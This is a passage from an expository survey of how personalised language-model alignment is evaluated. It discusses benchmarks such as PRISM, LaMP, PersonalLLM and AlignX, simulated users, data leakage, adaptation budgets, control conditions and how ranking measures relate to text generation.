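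PRISM also doesn't allow a direct calculation of the possible gain from personalization. Participants wrote their own prompts, so few people judged the same pair, and the design includes no repeated judgements. There is evidence that tastes differ. Kirk and colleagues found that preferences diverged even within groups of people who had asked practically the same question, such as whether God exists. They also estimated that US participants shown the most popular model alongside three random others would choose it only 45% of the time. However, Li and colleagues, who inspected PRISM's pairs while testing models trained on their own dataset, AlignX, found that most reflected widely shared values such as friendliness and empathy, which a single model trained on everyone's pooled data can learn. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, so the data contain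 little evidence about who likes long answers.

LaMP and the related benchmarks LongLaMP and LaMP-QA start from texts that people have written. In LaMP's writing tasks, a system receives an author's earlier texts and has to produce something close to another text by the same author. The earlier texts and the reference text are all real, and collecting them requires no new ratings. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li et al., 2026) classifies LaMP and LongLaMP as tests of style imitation. A good score on such a task shows that a system can write like the user, but not that the user would prefer its answers, since someone who writes terse emails may want detailed explanations.

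Real chats are closer to how people use an assistant. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,500 conversation histories selected from WildChat, a public collection of chats with language models. Each history has 6 to 249 turns. One language model extracted facts and preferences from the histories, another wrote test questions and reference answers, and human annotators checked the results. The tasks test whether a system can extract, update, retrieve and use information about a user.

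On AlpsBench's real chat histories, GPT-4.1 mini found 55% of the directly stated memories but only 0.3% of those it had to infer. Simpler data could hide this weakness, and Xiao and colleagues argue that synthetic dialogues tend to state preferences too openly. AlpsBench can test whether a system remembers and uses information from real conversations, but another language model, rather than the people who wrote the chats, judges whether the new responses suit the user.

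### Simulated and composite users

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, built the benchmark from which Dong and colleagues took Personal-LLM. They collected 10,402 prompts with eight responses each from strong language models, and scored every response with ten reward models. A simulated user is a weighted mixture of these:

R_u(x, y) = w_1 RM_1(x, y) + … + w_10 RM_10(x, y).

Each user's weights on the ten reward models are drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution, so they are nonnegative and sum to 1. The parameter α controls how much users differ. If α is very small, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model. If α is very large, every user weights the models almost equally, so all users have nearly the same preferences. The tester can therefore control how much personalisation could help by setting α. *PAFO* (2026) uses the same design for 100 users with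 20 samples each.

A common alternative is to give a model a description of a person and have it predict what that person would prefer. Zollo and colleagues tried this with 500 descriptions and one reward model. The most popular response won a majority of votes on nearly 90% of prompts, compared with about half of prompts for their weighted users. Pooling would satisfy most of the described people, so such a benchmark could make any adaptation method look unnecessary. But a reward model may be bad at simulating people from descriptions, so the result doesn't show that all described users are this similar.

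Other synthetic datasets can leave less room for gains from personalisation than they appear to. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,586 fictional people based on US census records, with added personalities and habits. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote a general answer and then rewrote it for one of these people. The dataset labels the rewrite as the preferred response, and a role-playing GPT-4 agreed 96% of the time. Because the rewrite is always preferred, a pooled model might score well by recognising rewritten text, without knowing anything about the user. Pairing a rewrite for one person with a rewrite for another would prevent this.

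Multiple-choice tests can have a similar flaw. Guo and colleagues generated 100 simulated users with 1,300 preferences in total. They suspect that models can often guess the right option because it looks different from the rest. If a user dislikes something, all three wrong options contain it. They therefore added true-or-false questions, which show one option at a time.

Most of the examples in AlignX come from Reddit, but its users are composites. Since the posts are anonymous, Li and colleagues had no individual histories to work with. They built each example as follows:

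1. A language model rates the replies to a post on 90 dimensions, such as agreeableness.
2. The builders pick two contrasting replies and designate one as preferred.
3. They search for other replies, or pairs of replies, that resemble this choice, whoever wrote them. Sixteen consistent ones become the user's history.
4. A language model compares the original two replies and writes a profile of someone who would prefer the designated one.

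The profile in step 4 comes from the test pair itself, so it nearly describes the right answer. In the main experiment, Li and colleagues' better method reached 91% accuracy with profiles but only about 60% with histories (guessing would give 50%). *POPI* (2025), which presents a later method, reports 90% with profiles and 53% to 54% with the two types of history. A high score with profiles shows that a model can follow a description. The history results are more relevant to learning from behaviour, but even they concern consistency across many people's posts, and no real person expressed the preference the model must predict.

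### Are unrealistic users good enough?

Zollo and colleagues defend their benchmark by analogy with ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test, and don't claim that their simulated users are realistic. They argue that telling 120 dog breeds apart is not a realistic task either, but methods that did better on ImageNet also did better in real applications. Collecting human feedback every time a developer changes a method would be impractical. Castricato and colleagues add that a fixed set of human ratings cannot be used to judge new text, whereas a simulated user can judge every new model under the same conditions.

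The case for synthetic data is strongest for diagnosis. Perfectly consistent users with opposite tastes should be easy to tell apart, so when the user-ID method gets only 50% on P-SOUPS, noisy users are unlikely to be the cause. A tester can also vary one property at a time, such as the amount of disagreement, and see which methods benefit. Dong and colleagues defend their use of synthetic data on similar grounds, citing the view in Balog and Zhai's *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) that a simulation need not be perfect to be useful. But Balog and Zhai also require simulated behaviour to match observations of real users in similar situations, and say that otherwise nobody can trust the insights.

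There is little evidence that simulated users match real people. Zollo and colleagues gave their simulated users questions from US opinion surveys and compared the answers with those of real respondents. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the simulated population scored 0.839, higher than any language model in the original survey study. But this score compares the spread of opinion across whole populations, so it doesn't show that any simulated user has a combination of tastes found in a real person. Many studies also don't specify whom they mean to represent. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 studies that used synthetic personas and found that 43% targeted an undifferentiated "general population".

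The ImageNet analogy also requires progress on the benchmark to carry over to other data, and the evidence for this is mixed. When Li and colleagues trained on all of AlignX instead of 7% of it, their method that reads profiles and histories directly rose from 71% to 75% on AlignX's own test but fell from 77% to 68% on PRISM. Their other method, which first infers the user's preferences, improved on both, though it reached only 56% on PRISM. Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026), in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, trained models with profiles drawn from real social media posts or with invented ones. The real profiles gave better results in 13 of 15 recommendation tests but did not improve predictions of PRISM preferences. They attribute the lack of improvement to fitting the profiles into PRISM's fixed categories.

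Weighted mixtures would also give LoRe an advantage, because it predicts a user with the same formula that Zollo and colleagues use for their simulated users. LoRe would start with the correct form of every user's taste, which it may not have with real people. A fair comparison of LoRe with PAL or VPL would need some users whose preferences follow another pattern, such as Jonas's liking for detail only in recipes.

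Perfect consistency is easier to correct. If a tester randomly reverses 10% of the held-out choices, a method with true accuracy A will score 0.9A + 0.1(1 − A) = 0.1 + 0.8A on average. Every gap between methods shrinks by a fifth, so the 36-point gap on P-SOUPS becomes about 29 points. Reversing choices in the training data as well would show which methods can learn a user's taste from inconsistent answers.

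## Giving every method the same history and the same controls

Two methods tested on the same dataset may still learn from different amounts of information about each user. An offline test can prevent this because it uses existing ratings, so the tester decides which ones each method receives.

### The offline design

The test has six steps:

1. Divide the users into training users and new users.
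2. Let each method learn its shared parameters θ from the training users' ratings.
3. Split each new user's ratings into a history and held-out items.
4. Give every method the same history and the same adaptation budget, and let it produce an adapted instance for that user.
5. Freeze the instance, so that it learns nothing from the held-out items.
6. Score the instance on the held-out items, then average within each user and across users.

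Rezk and colleagues state this design formally and apply it to three datasets, including Pref-LaMP, their own collection of researchers' abstracts and titles.

| Dataset | Training users | Pairs per training user | New users | Pairs per new user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 10 | 2,097 | 31 | 100 |
| PRISM | 1,232 | 22.1 | 139 | 14.5 |
| Pref-LaMP | 485 | 48.8 | 126 | 49.2 |

TL;DR gives a method a lot of data on ten people, from which it must infer how the tastes of 31 others might vary, while PRISM gives it a little data on each of many people. If the tester holds out half of a new PRISM user's pairs, about seven remain as history. That may be enough for VPL, but it is far too little to train a separate reward model for each user. A ranking on PRISM therefore applies to very short histories.

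Freezing the instance puts a method that learns continuously at a disadvantage. For such methods, the tester can instead reveal each rating after the method predicts it, as long as every method gets the same ratings in the same order.

### Leakage across users, prompts and time

Leakage means that a method learns something about the held-out answers that it could not know in real use. It can happen in three ways.

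If a supposedly new user's ratings also appear in the training data, the shared parameters may already contain that user's tastes. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, studied this on an older LaMP task, in which a language model assigns a news article to one of 15 categories using six earlier articles from the same user. Because LaMP splits this task by date, 314 of the 323 test users also appeared in the study's training data. A lookup of each user's most frequent category in the training data, which ignores the article, was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for always guessing the most common category overall.

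Romanova and colleagues then trained models on half of the users and tested them on both halves. For users in the training half, using their own history instead of a similar user's raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. For the other users, the gain was 0.65 points (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2). Each model was trained on half as many people as before, so a small benefit for new users remains possible.

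A history can also serve simply to identify the user. In another run, the researchers assigned each user another person's history and kept that pairing fixed throughout training and testing. Accuracy was 78.9%, almost the same as the 79.4% with users' own histories. When they switched these models to the users' own histories, accuracy fell to 76.1%. The models may have learned to recognise each borrowed history as a label for a particular user, though they may also have learned from its topics.

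In PRISM, several pairs can come from the same prompt. If a user's history shows that she prefers response A to B and B to C, a method can deduce that she prefers A to C without learning anything about her taste. All pairs from one conversation should therefore go together, either in the user's history or in the test set.

A similar problem arises when training users have judged the same pair of responses that the tester holds out for a new user. A shared reward model has then learned which response most people liked, while a reward model trained on one user's history hasn't. To test methods on new prompts as well as new users, the tester has to split both between training and testing. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept a fifth of its problems out of training for this reason.

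Near-duplicates are harder to find than exact copies, so Romanova and colleagues removed the 9.7% of test articles that most resembled the user's history. The advantage of using a user's own history rather than a similar user's was 3.6 points before the removal and 3.7 points after it. Near-duplicates therefore do not explain the advantage.

**Across time.** A random split lets a method use later ratings to predict earlier ones. This does little harm if the user's tastes are stable, but it can reverse a ranking if they change. Suppose a user chooses the shorter answer 90% of the time in her first 70 comparisons, then changes jobs and chooses the longer answer 90% of the time in the next 30. One method gives all past ratings equal weight and predicts that she will choose the shorter answer. Another uses only the latest ten ratings and predicts the longer one. With 20 comparisons held out,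 their expected accuracies are:

| Held-out comparisons | Method using all ratings | Method using the latest ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20 chosen at random | 66% | 34% |
| The latest 20 | 10% | 90% |

On average, 14 of the 20 random comparisons come from before the change, so the random split favours the method with the outdated picture of the user. Holding out her latest comparisons better matches how she would use the system. The shared parameters should also come only from data before the cut-off date, or they may reflect later changes in other people's tastes.

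Splitting the data by date can leave the same users in both the training and test sets, as in the news task. A test of new users whose tastes may change needs data split by both user and date.

### What a method may spend

An adaptation budget includes at least the number of preference pairs, the tokens of history in the prompt, the computation and the user's effort. Two methods can be equal in one of these and very different in another.

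*Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these costs for methods that add selected records from a user's history to the prompt. The paper's own method, ENOUGH, adds records one at a time and can stop at any point, including before it adds any. BM25 is a standard keyword search method. The quality index combines six LaMP tasks, with ENOUGH set to 100.

| Method | Tokens of history | Model calls per request | Median time | Quality |
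|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENOUGH | 510 | 1 | 370 ms | 100.0 |
| PURPLE | 905 | 1 | 398 ms | 96.5 |
| REPLUG | 1,388 | 5 | 1,323 ms | 95.4 |
| BM25 | 905 | 1 | 360 ms | 91.0 |

PURPLE and BM25 use equally long histories, so the 5.5-point gap between them reflects which records they choose and in what order. REPLUG uses far more tokens and time than PURPLE and scores slightly lower. The table covers only the tokens and time used to answer a request. Training ENOUGH's selector also requires running the language model on many possible selections, whereas BM25 needs no training. A fair report gives the computation for both training and answering requests, because a company with a million users can spread the training over all of them.

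A larger budget of retrieved records doesn't always improve results. When Liu and colleagues used a fixed number of records, quality was highest with five and fell by 0.8 points with ten. The share of cases in which the history made the result worse than no history rose from 23% to 32%. Requiring every method to use ten records would penalise methods that work best with five, so the budget should be an upper limit that lets methods use fewer.

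User effort is the hardest part to compare, since reading two long answers takes longer than answering a question on a scale from 1 to 5. Minutes of the user's time would be a common unit, but tests that use existing ratings usually have to estimate them.

### Scores at several budgets

The ranking of methods can change as the user history grows, so comparing them at a single history length gives only a partial answer. Plotting each method's score against history length lets readers find the results for the amount of history they have.

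Researchers can use a curve of score against budget to compare methods' scores at a fixed budget, or to compare the budgets they need to reach a fixed score. Bose and colleagues compared how many questions two methods needed to ask simulated users before answering. Their own method, CAPE, learns in advance which preferences tend to go together and uses each reply to update its estimate of the user's whole profile. The other method was a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. On mathematics problems, the language model needed about 2.5 times as many questions as CAPE to reach the same score. On social and commonsense problems, its score after 15 questions was still below CAPE's after one.

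Dong and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming a fixed amount of data per user. In their own test on Personal-LLM, each new user supplied 30, 100 or 300 preference pairs. At half a minute per comparison, this would take a real person 15 minutes, 50 minutes or two and a half hours. Several of their methods, including the reward model with P-DPO's loss, have no built-in way to adapt to a new user. They therefore added two simple alternatives:

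- **Borrow a similar user's model.** The system finds the existing user whose preferences best match the new user's and applies that person's reward model unchanged.
- **Continue training the pooled model.** The system takes the reward model trained on everyone's data and trains it for one more pass on the new user's pairs.

Using a similar user's model was only slightly better than the pooled baseline. GPO, which learns to predict preferences from examples, did much better than both. With 30 to 300 preference pairs, it approached the accuracy of individual reward models trained on the full dataset of 100,000 samples.

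For users in the training data, GPO had ranked only third on this dataset. A company that chose a method by its results for existing users could therefore pick one that doesn't help new customers. Dong and colleagues describe the accuracy of the individual models as a theoretical upper bound, but the model with P-DPO's loss had exceeded that accuracy by 2 points for existing users, so it is better treated as a strong reference. Real people are less consistent than these simulated users, so they would probably need to provide more than 30 pairs to give the same information.

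### Four controls

Equal histories and budgets make methods comparable. To find out why a method scores well, the tester also needs controls, which are extra runs that differ from the main one in a known way.

| Control | What the tester runs | What the comparison can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Generic model | The starting model, without any preference data | The starting model was already this good |
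| Pooled baseline | One model trained on everyone's data, without identities | The gain comes from learning what people in general like |
| Swapped-user control | Each user's held-out items on an instance adapted to somebody else | Any adapted instance would do equally well |
| Oracle condition | A system that receives the user's true preferences | The system could not use the preferences even if it knew them |

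Suppose that a tester gets these scores out of 100, averaged over many users:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Generic model | 62 |
| Pooled baseline | 71 |
| Other users' instances | 72 |
| User's own instance | 74 |

The instance adapted to a given user beats the generic model by 12 points on that user's items. The pooled baseline, which ignores user identity, gains 9 of those points. Instances adapted to other users gain 1 more, perhaps because adaptation includes some extra training that helps with any user's items. Only the remaining 2 points depend on using the right user's instance.

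The 2 points that are personal are also difficult to measure. With a hundred users giving ten judgements each, as in the earlier example of Ana, the standard error could still be almost 2 points, and halving it would take four times as many users. A study large enough to establish the 12-point gain clearly may therefore be far too small to establish the personal part.

### The pooled baseline needs the same data

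The pooled baseline should learn from the training users and from the new users' histories, with all names removed. Without those histories, it would lack information that the adapted instances have, such as which subjects the new users ask about.

In *Understanding Personalization Gains in Whisper ASR*, Katkov and Liotta (2026) compared OpenAI's speech-to-text model Whisper with and without small add-ons called adapters. They trained one adapter on recordings from all selected groups of speakers, and a separate adapter for each group. They split each group's recordings into 60% for training, 20% for development and 20% for testing. Every group contributed 200 short training recordings in one dataset and 80 longer ones in the other two. All systems were tested on the same held-out recordings.

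The next table gives the word error rates for Whisper small. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken, so lower is better.

| Recordings | Unadapted | Pooled adapter | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxPopuli (parliamentary speeches) | 11.13 | 8.65 | 10.37 |
| Common Voice (volunteers' recordings) | 9.38 | 9.12 | 9.47 |
| LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | 5.54 | 5.59 | 5.51 |

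On VoxPopuli, the separate adapters reduce the error rate by 0.76 points, while the pooled adapter reduces it by 2.48 points. Without the pooled adapter for comparison, the 0.76-point reduction would look like a benefit of personalisation. Katkov and Liotta also tested the tenth of Common Voice groups with the highest error rates, where individual help might seem most useful. The pooled adapter did better than the separate ones there with all four sizes of Whisper. They conclude that much of the gain comes from shared features of the recordings and transcripts.

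This comparison shows a developer how best to use a given collection of recordings. It doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because the pooled adapter was trained on every group's recordings and each separate adapter on only one group's. The groups also come from labels in the data, which may not exactly match individual speakers.

Speech also differs from preference in that a recording has one correct transcript, so one adapter can in principle serve all speakers. That is impossible when users' preferences conflict. But pooling can be hard to beat on preference data too. On PRISM, Rezk and colleagues' pooled reward model was more accurate than all of their personalised ones.

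### Whose history to swap in

The swapped-user control is cheap, since the instances already exist and the tester only has to pair them with different users' items. Its result depends heavily on whose instance or history the tester chooses. Romanova and colleagues varied this choice on the news task:

| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Assembled from other users' articles to match the user's in category and content | 78.4% |
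| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, in a model trained with histories | 74.5% |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |

The user's own history raises accuracy by only 2.3 points over a model trained without histories. Replacing it with a random user's history lowers accuracy by 10.1 points, but most of that drop is harm from the wrong history, so it overstates how much the model gains from personal information. The last two rows also show why the no-history baseline must be trained separately. A model trained with histories does worse when the history is removed at test time, which makes the gain look like 4.8 points instead of 2.3.

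Much of the drop from swapping histories comes from their topics. When the researchers reduced each history to the six articles' category labels, using a random user's labels still lowered performance by 8.7 points. A history that mentions only sport helps little with an article about politics, whoever it belongs to.

The choice of replacement history matters for preference tests as well. Jonas's four cooking comparisons help a system answer his next cooking question. If a random person's history replaces them, it may contain no cooking, so a drop in the score could reflect only the lack of relevant examples. A better replacement would come from someone who has also compared recipes but may have chosen differently.

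Liu and colleagues matched individual records in this way. For each record they looked for one from another user with a similar task, content, length and date, and a similar relevance to the current request. They did not match what the two people had actually done. Their measure was the increase in the log-probability per token that a language model gives to the user's real answer, compared with having no history:

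| Records in the prompt | Increase |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.041 |
| Matched records from other users | 0.024 |
| Another user's whole history | 0.005 |

The share of the gain that is specific to the user is 88% when measured by the whole-history swap, but 41% when measured by the matched records. The 41% figure is more credible, although the matching covered only 87.5% of records. It may even be too high for ordinary retrieval, because ENOUGH chooses records partly for their advantage over matched replacements.

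In some tests, a user's own history helps little or no more than another user's. On four other LaMP tasks, Romanova and colleagues saw almost no difference between a user's own history and a random user's. In a small trial on movie tagging with new users, accuracy was 50.0% with the user's own history, 50.1% with a similar user's and 45.1% with the history removed. Having a history added about 5 points, whether it was the user's own or a similar user's. This trial used one training run and didn't include a model trained without histories.

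The pooled baseline and the swapped-user control therefore work best together. If other people's instances score below the pooled baseline, as random histories do on the news task, the wrong history is lowering the score, and the gain over the pooled baseline is the fairer estimate of the benefit to the user. If they score above it, as in the invented example, some of that gain doesn't come from adapting to the individual. The safer estimate is how far the user's own instance scores above the pooled baseline or other people's instances, whichever is higher.

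### The percentage-of-oracle score

Bose and colleagues combine two of the controls in a single number:

% of oracle = 100 × (S_method − S_generic) / (S_oracle − S_generic).

Here S is the average score of a response. The generic system knows nothing about the user's preferences, and the oracle knows all of them. A method gets 0% if it does no better than the generic system and 100% if it matches the oracle. If the oracle scores poorly, the language model can't follow preferences even when it has them. If the oracle scores well and the method doesn't, the method has failed to learn the user's preferences.

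The oracle condition requires knowing the user's true preferences, so it is easiest with simulated users. In this study, each simulated user had a written preference profile. Every method asked up to five questions and predicted a profile. GPT-4.1 then wrote the response for every method and judged how well it fitted the true profile. With real people, a tester could use their stated preferences, but people may not know or mention everything that affects their choices.

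| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average preferences, no questions | 73% | 74% | 82% | 72% |
| Reinforcement learning | 71% | 76% | 71% | 55% |
| CAPE | 77% | 80% | 87% | 78% |

The first row is a form of pooled baseline. It assumes that every user has the average preferences, asks no questions, and still achieves most of the possible gain. CAPE's 77% to 87% is therefore a poor measure of how well it learns individual tastes. It beats the average by 4 to 6 points. If the starting point is the average instead of the generic system, CAPE covers 16% to 29% of the distance to the oracle, which is a better measure of what its questions contribute.

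The percentage becomes unreliable when the generic system is already close to the oracle. An improvement of 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 5, for example, could easily be chance, because average scores in the study by Bose and colleagues varied by 0.01 to 0.04 from trial to trial.

| Generic | Oracle | Value of a 0.03 improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 4.50 | 2 percentage points |
| 4.40 | 4.50 | 30 percentage points |

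Averaging percentages across users makes this worse. Imagine two users, both with a small or large gap between the generic system and the oracle:

| User | Generic | Oracle | Method | % of oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 80% |
| Second | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.2 | −200% |

The method raises the average score from 3.7 to 4.0, and the oracle's average is 4.25, so applying the formula to these averages gives 55%. The mean of the two percentages is −60%, which wrongly suggests that the method does serious damage. The tester should therefore average the raw scores first and publish them next to the percentage, with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the denominator. If that interval comes close to zero, it is better to leave the percentage out.

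### Replaying recorded conversations

Ratings of fixed pairs are enough to test how a method ranks responses. Comparing systems in conversation is harder because each reply influences what the user says next, so two systems soon face different questions. Replay avoids this by stopping recorded conversations at chosen points and having every system write the next reply.

*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, called PersTurnBench. It draws on Chinese conversations in which people planned recipes, gifts, trips or how to learn a new skill, and rated every reply from 1 to 5. The benchmark uses 300 points in these conversations, from 90 users. At each point, a system receives the conversation up to the user's latest request and writes one reply. The conversation ends there, so the reply cannot affect later items.

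An evaluator based on the small language model Qwen3-8B predicts how the original users would rate the new replies. It reads the user's rated conversations about other kinds of task and summarises what separates a 3 from a 4, and a 4 from a 5, for this person. It then scores the new reply, and a final step adjusts the scores to the user's usual distribution of ratings. The same evaluator scores every system. The benchmark averages scores within each user before averaging across users, so people with many recorded turns don't count more than others.

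In the main comparison of seven models, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest averages, at 4.81, 4.80 and 4.79. GPT-5.5 followed with 4.69, Claude Opus 4.7 with 4.64, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 4.63 and MiniMax M2.7 with 4.43. The confidence intervals of the top three overlap almost completely, so their order means little. None of the seven models received the user's earlier conversations, so a personalised judge was comparing generic models.

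A smaller experiment comes closer to testing adaptation. Three other models wrote replies with and without excerpts from the same user's past conversations. The excerpts did not raise any of the average scores. Qwen3-8B's average, for example, fell from 4.47 to 4.37 or 4.38, depending on how the system chose the excerpts. Wang and colleagues conclude that adding raw excerpts to the prompt is not enough.

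The evaluator may also have missed an improvement. Its predictions correlate at 0.36 with people's ratings of the original replies. That is better than the judges without personal information, which reached at most 0.21, but it leaves most of the variation in the ratings unexplained. For finding unsatisfactory replies, its F1 score, which combines the share it finds with how often the replies it flags are unsatisfactory, is 0.37 out of 1. Freezing the evaluator gives every system the same judge, but the judge's errors may still affect some systems more than others. In the smaller experiment, Qwen3-8B scored highest of the three models under an evaluator built on Qwen3-8B itself. One possible reason is that the evaluator gives higher scores to replies in its own style.

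Replay also can't show how another system would have changed the conversation. Suppose Ana asks for help with a trip to Lisbon. The recorded assistant suggests expensive hotels, and she replies that she wants something cheaper. A system that had learned from her history that she travels on a small budget would have suggested hostels in its first reply, and she would not have written the second message. If the replay starts at that message, the conversation gives every system her preference, so the system that had already learned it has no advantage.

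The opposite error can also occur when a clarifying question satisfies Ana less than an immediate answer but leads to much better replies later, because replay counts only the first effect. Wang and colleagues accept this limit and leave adaptation over several turns to interactive studies, in which a person or a simulated user responds to what each system wrote. Within a replay, the tester can at least report results for opening requests separately, since no earlier reply has influenced what the user asks or revealed what the user wants.

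## Scoring a method's rankings or the text it writes

Once every method has learned from the same history, the tester can give each one two existing responses and check whether it ranks the user's choice higher, or have it write something new and assess the text. Rankings are easy to score because the user has already chosen between the responses. But people use an assistant for what it writes, so a ranking test is a good guide only if methods that rank well also write well.

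### Four measures

**Reward accuracy**, used in the earlier comparisons, is the share of held-out pairs that a reward model ranks as the user did.

**Policy accuracy** is the same share, computed with the scoring rule that guides the language model as it writes. For guided decoding, Rezk and colleagues score a response by summing each token's log-probability plus λ times its reward, as the decoding rule does, over the whole response.

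The two measures can give different results. Suppose the rewards along the answer Jonas chose sum to 3 and those along the answer he rejected sum to 1, while their log-probabilities sum to −40 and −36. With λ = 1, the steering rule gives totals of −37 and −35, so the rejected answer scores higher. With λ = 3, the totals are −31 and −33, so the chosen answer scores higher.

**Similarity to the user's own text** requires a text the user wrote for the same prompt. ROUGE-1 measures how many words two texts share, ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, and BERTScore compares meanings using embeddings. If an author's title is "Learning user preferences from few comparisons", then "Learning preferences from few user comparisons" scores 100% on ROUGE-1 and 83% on ROUGE-L. "Inferring what people like with little data" scores zero on both, although it means much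 the same.

**A rubric score** comes from a judge, usually a language model, that checks the response against a list of what the user wants. If Jonas wants exact quantities, a pan temperature and no introduction in his pancake recipe, a response that meets two of these three requirements scores 67%.

### From ranking to steering

Rezk and colleagues compared these measures on the new users from TL;DR, PRISM and Pref-LaMP. They tested LoRe, PReF, PAL, VPL, P-DPO and MPU, which gives each user a small separate network. They also tested pooled reward models, including GenARM, which learns to score text token by token, as guided decoding requires.

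These are the results on TL;DR, for the smallest and largest language models:

| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy, 135M parameters | Policy accuracy, 1.7B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | 87.0% | – | – |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| MPU, averaged version | 77.8% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| MPU | 76.8% | 50.0% | 55.1% |
| Pooled reward model | 73.7% | 58.8% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 59.8% | 60.7% |
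| PReF | 65.3% | 46.7% | 49.7% |
| GenARM (pooled) | 53.7% | 53.1% | 62.6% |
| Pooled, reward averaged over tokens | 38.7% | 53.1% | 62.5% |
| Language model without guidance | – | 62.0% | 64.6% |

LoRe keeps almost all of its accuracy when it steers a language model. Every other method scores below the unguided model, including MPU, whose reward accuracy is 77%.

Rezk and colleagues use Kendall's τ to compare how reward accuracy and policy accuracy rank the methods. The statistic is the share of method pairs that the two measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. On TL;DR, τ was 0.31 for the smallest language model and 0.08 and 0.09 for the larger ones. On PRISM, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.29.

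LoRe accounts for much of the agreement on TL;DR, because it comes first on both measures among the eight methods that have both scores. Going by the averages in the table, the two measures rank only 10 of the 21 pairs among the other seven methods in the same order at 135 million parameters, and only 5 at 1.7 billion. With so few methods, however, τ would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.29 even if the measures were unrelated. The results show that high reward accuracy doesn't guarantee good steering, but how strongly the two are linked in general remains very uncertain.

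The likely cause is that the steering rule depends on rewards for unfinished responses, which most reward models aren't trained to score. Rezk and colleagues chose the λ that gave the highest policy accuracy on training users. With a large λ, the rewards outweigh the language model's probabilities, so MPU should have kept most of its 77% if its rewards for unfinished responses were sound. Response length may also contribute. The published formulas divide by the number of tokens for the unguided model but not for guided decoding, so guided decoding puts long responses at a disadvantage.

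### The pooled model's lead on PRISM

In the main PRISM results, the pooled reward model has a reward accuracy of 77.9%, and PReF, the best personalised method, has 74.3%. Rezk and colleagues conclude that personalisation fails on such varied preferences. Because policy accuracy takes a lot of computation, however, these results use only one test item for each of the 139 new users. An appendix gives reward accuracy on the full test set:

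| Method | One item per user | Full test set |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| PReF | 74.3% | 62.7% |
| PAL | 70.7% | 62.5% |
| VPL | 68.4% | 60.3% |
| LoRe | 66.0% | 56.5% |

On the full set, the pooled model's lead over PReF shrinks from 3.6 points to 1.8, a lead that could easily be chance. The pooled model's score is also 13 points lower than on the 139 selected items. That difference is more than three standard errors for a random sample of that size, so the selected items were probably easier than the rest. No personalised method beats pooling on either set, but the full results are compatible with a tie between pooling and the best of them.

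The small test set also weakens the claim that the ranking reverses when the reward models steer text generation. With the smallest language model, VPL has a policy accuracy of 66.4% and the pooled model 64.5%, a difference of fewer than three of the 139 users. With the 3B and 7B language models, the pooled model is slightly ahead.

### Titles that researchers wrote themselves

Pref-LaMP lets a tester compare new text with what the user really wrote. Each prompt is the abstract of a research paper. The chosen response is the title that the author gave it, and the rejected response is the title of another paper with a similar abstract. The system learns from some of an author's pairs and then writes titles for other abstracts by the same author. This table gives ROUGE-1 for four sizes of language model, together with each reward model's accuracy on the pairs:

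| System | Reward accuracy | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance or examples | – | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternating training | 85.0% | 35.1 | 38.6 | 39.7 | 41.1 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 31.0 | 35.2 | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
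| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

The pooled reward model is 19 points more accurate than LoRe, yet both lead to the same ROUGE-1. Across methods, neither reward accuracy nor policy accuracy correlates positively with ROUGE-1 at any model size (Kendall's τ is between −0.16 and −0.02).

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The pooled model, LoRe and the averaged version of MPU differ greatly in reward accuracy, but their ROUGE-1 scores are within 0.05 points of each other at every size, most likely because the rewards hardly changed the titles. For this dataset, Rezk and colleagues chose λ partly for high ROUGE-1 and fluent text, which may have favoured weak guidance. The small gain over the unguided model could then come from the decoding procedure that all three share, which a run with λ = 0 would test. VPL and LoRe with alternating training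 vary by 8 to 16 points from run to run, so a few failed runs may explain their low averages.

The preference pairs have a more basic problem, because the rejected title belongs to another paper. If the abstract describes a parser for Turkish and one of the titles mentions Finnish, a reader can pick the right title without knowing anything about the author. The results suggest that this happens often, since the pooled reward model, which has no information about the author, gets 85% right and no personalised method does better. Reward accuracy on Pref-LaMP therefore mostly measures how well a model matches titles to abstracts, and there is little reason to expect that skill to predict how well the model writes in a particular author's style.

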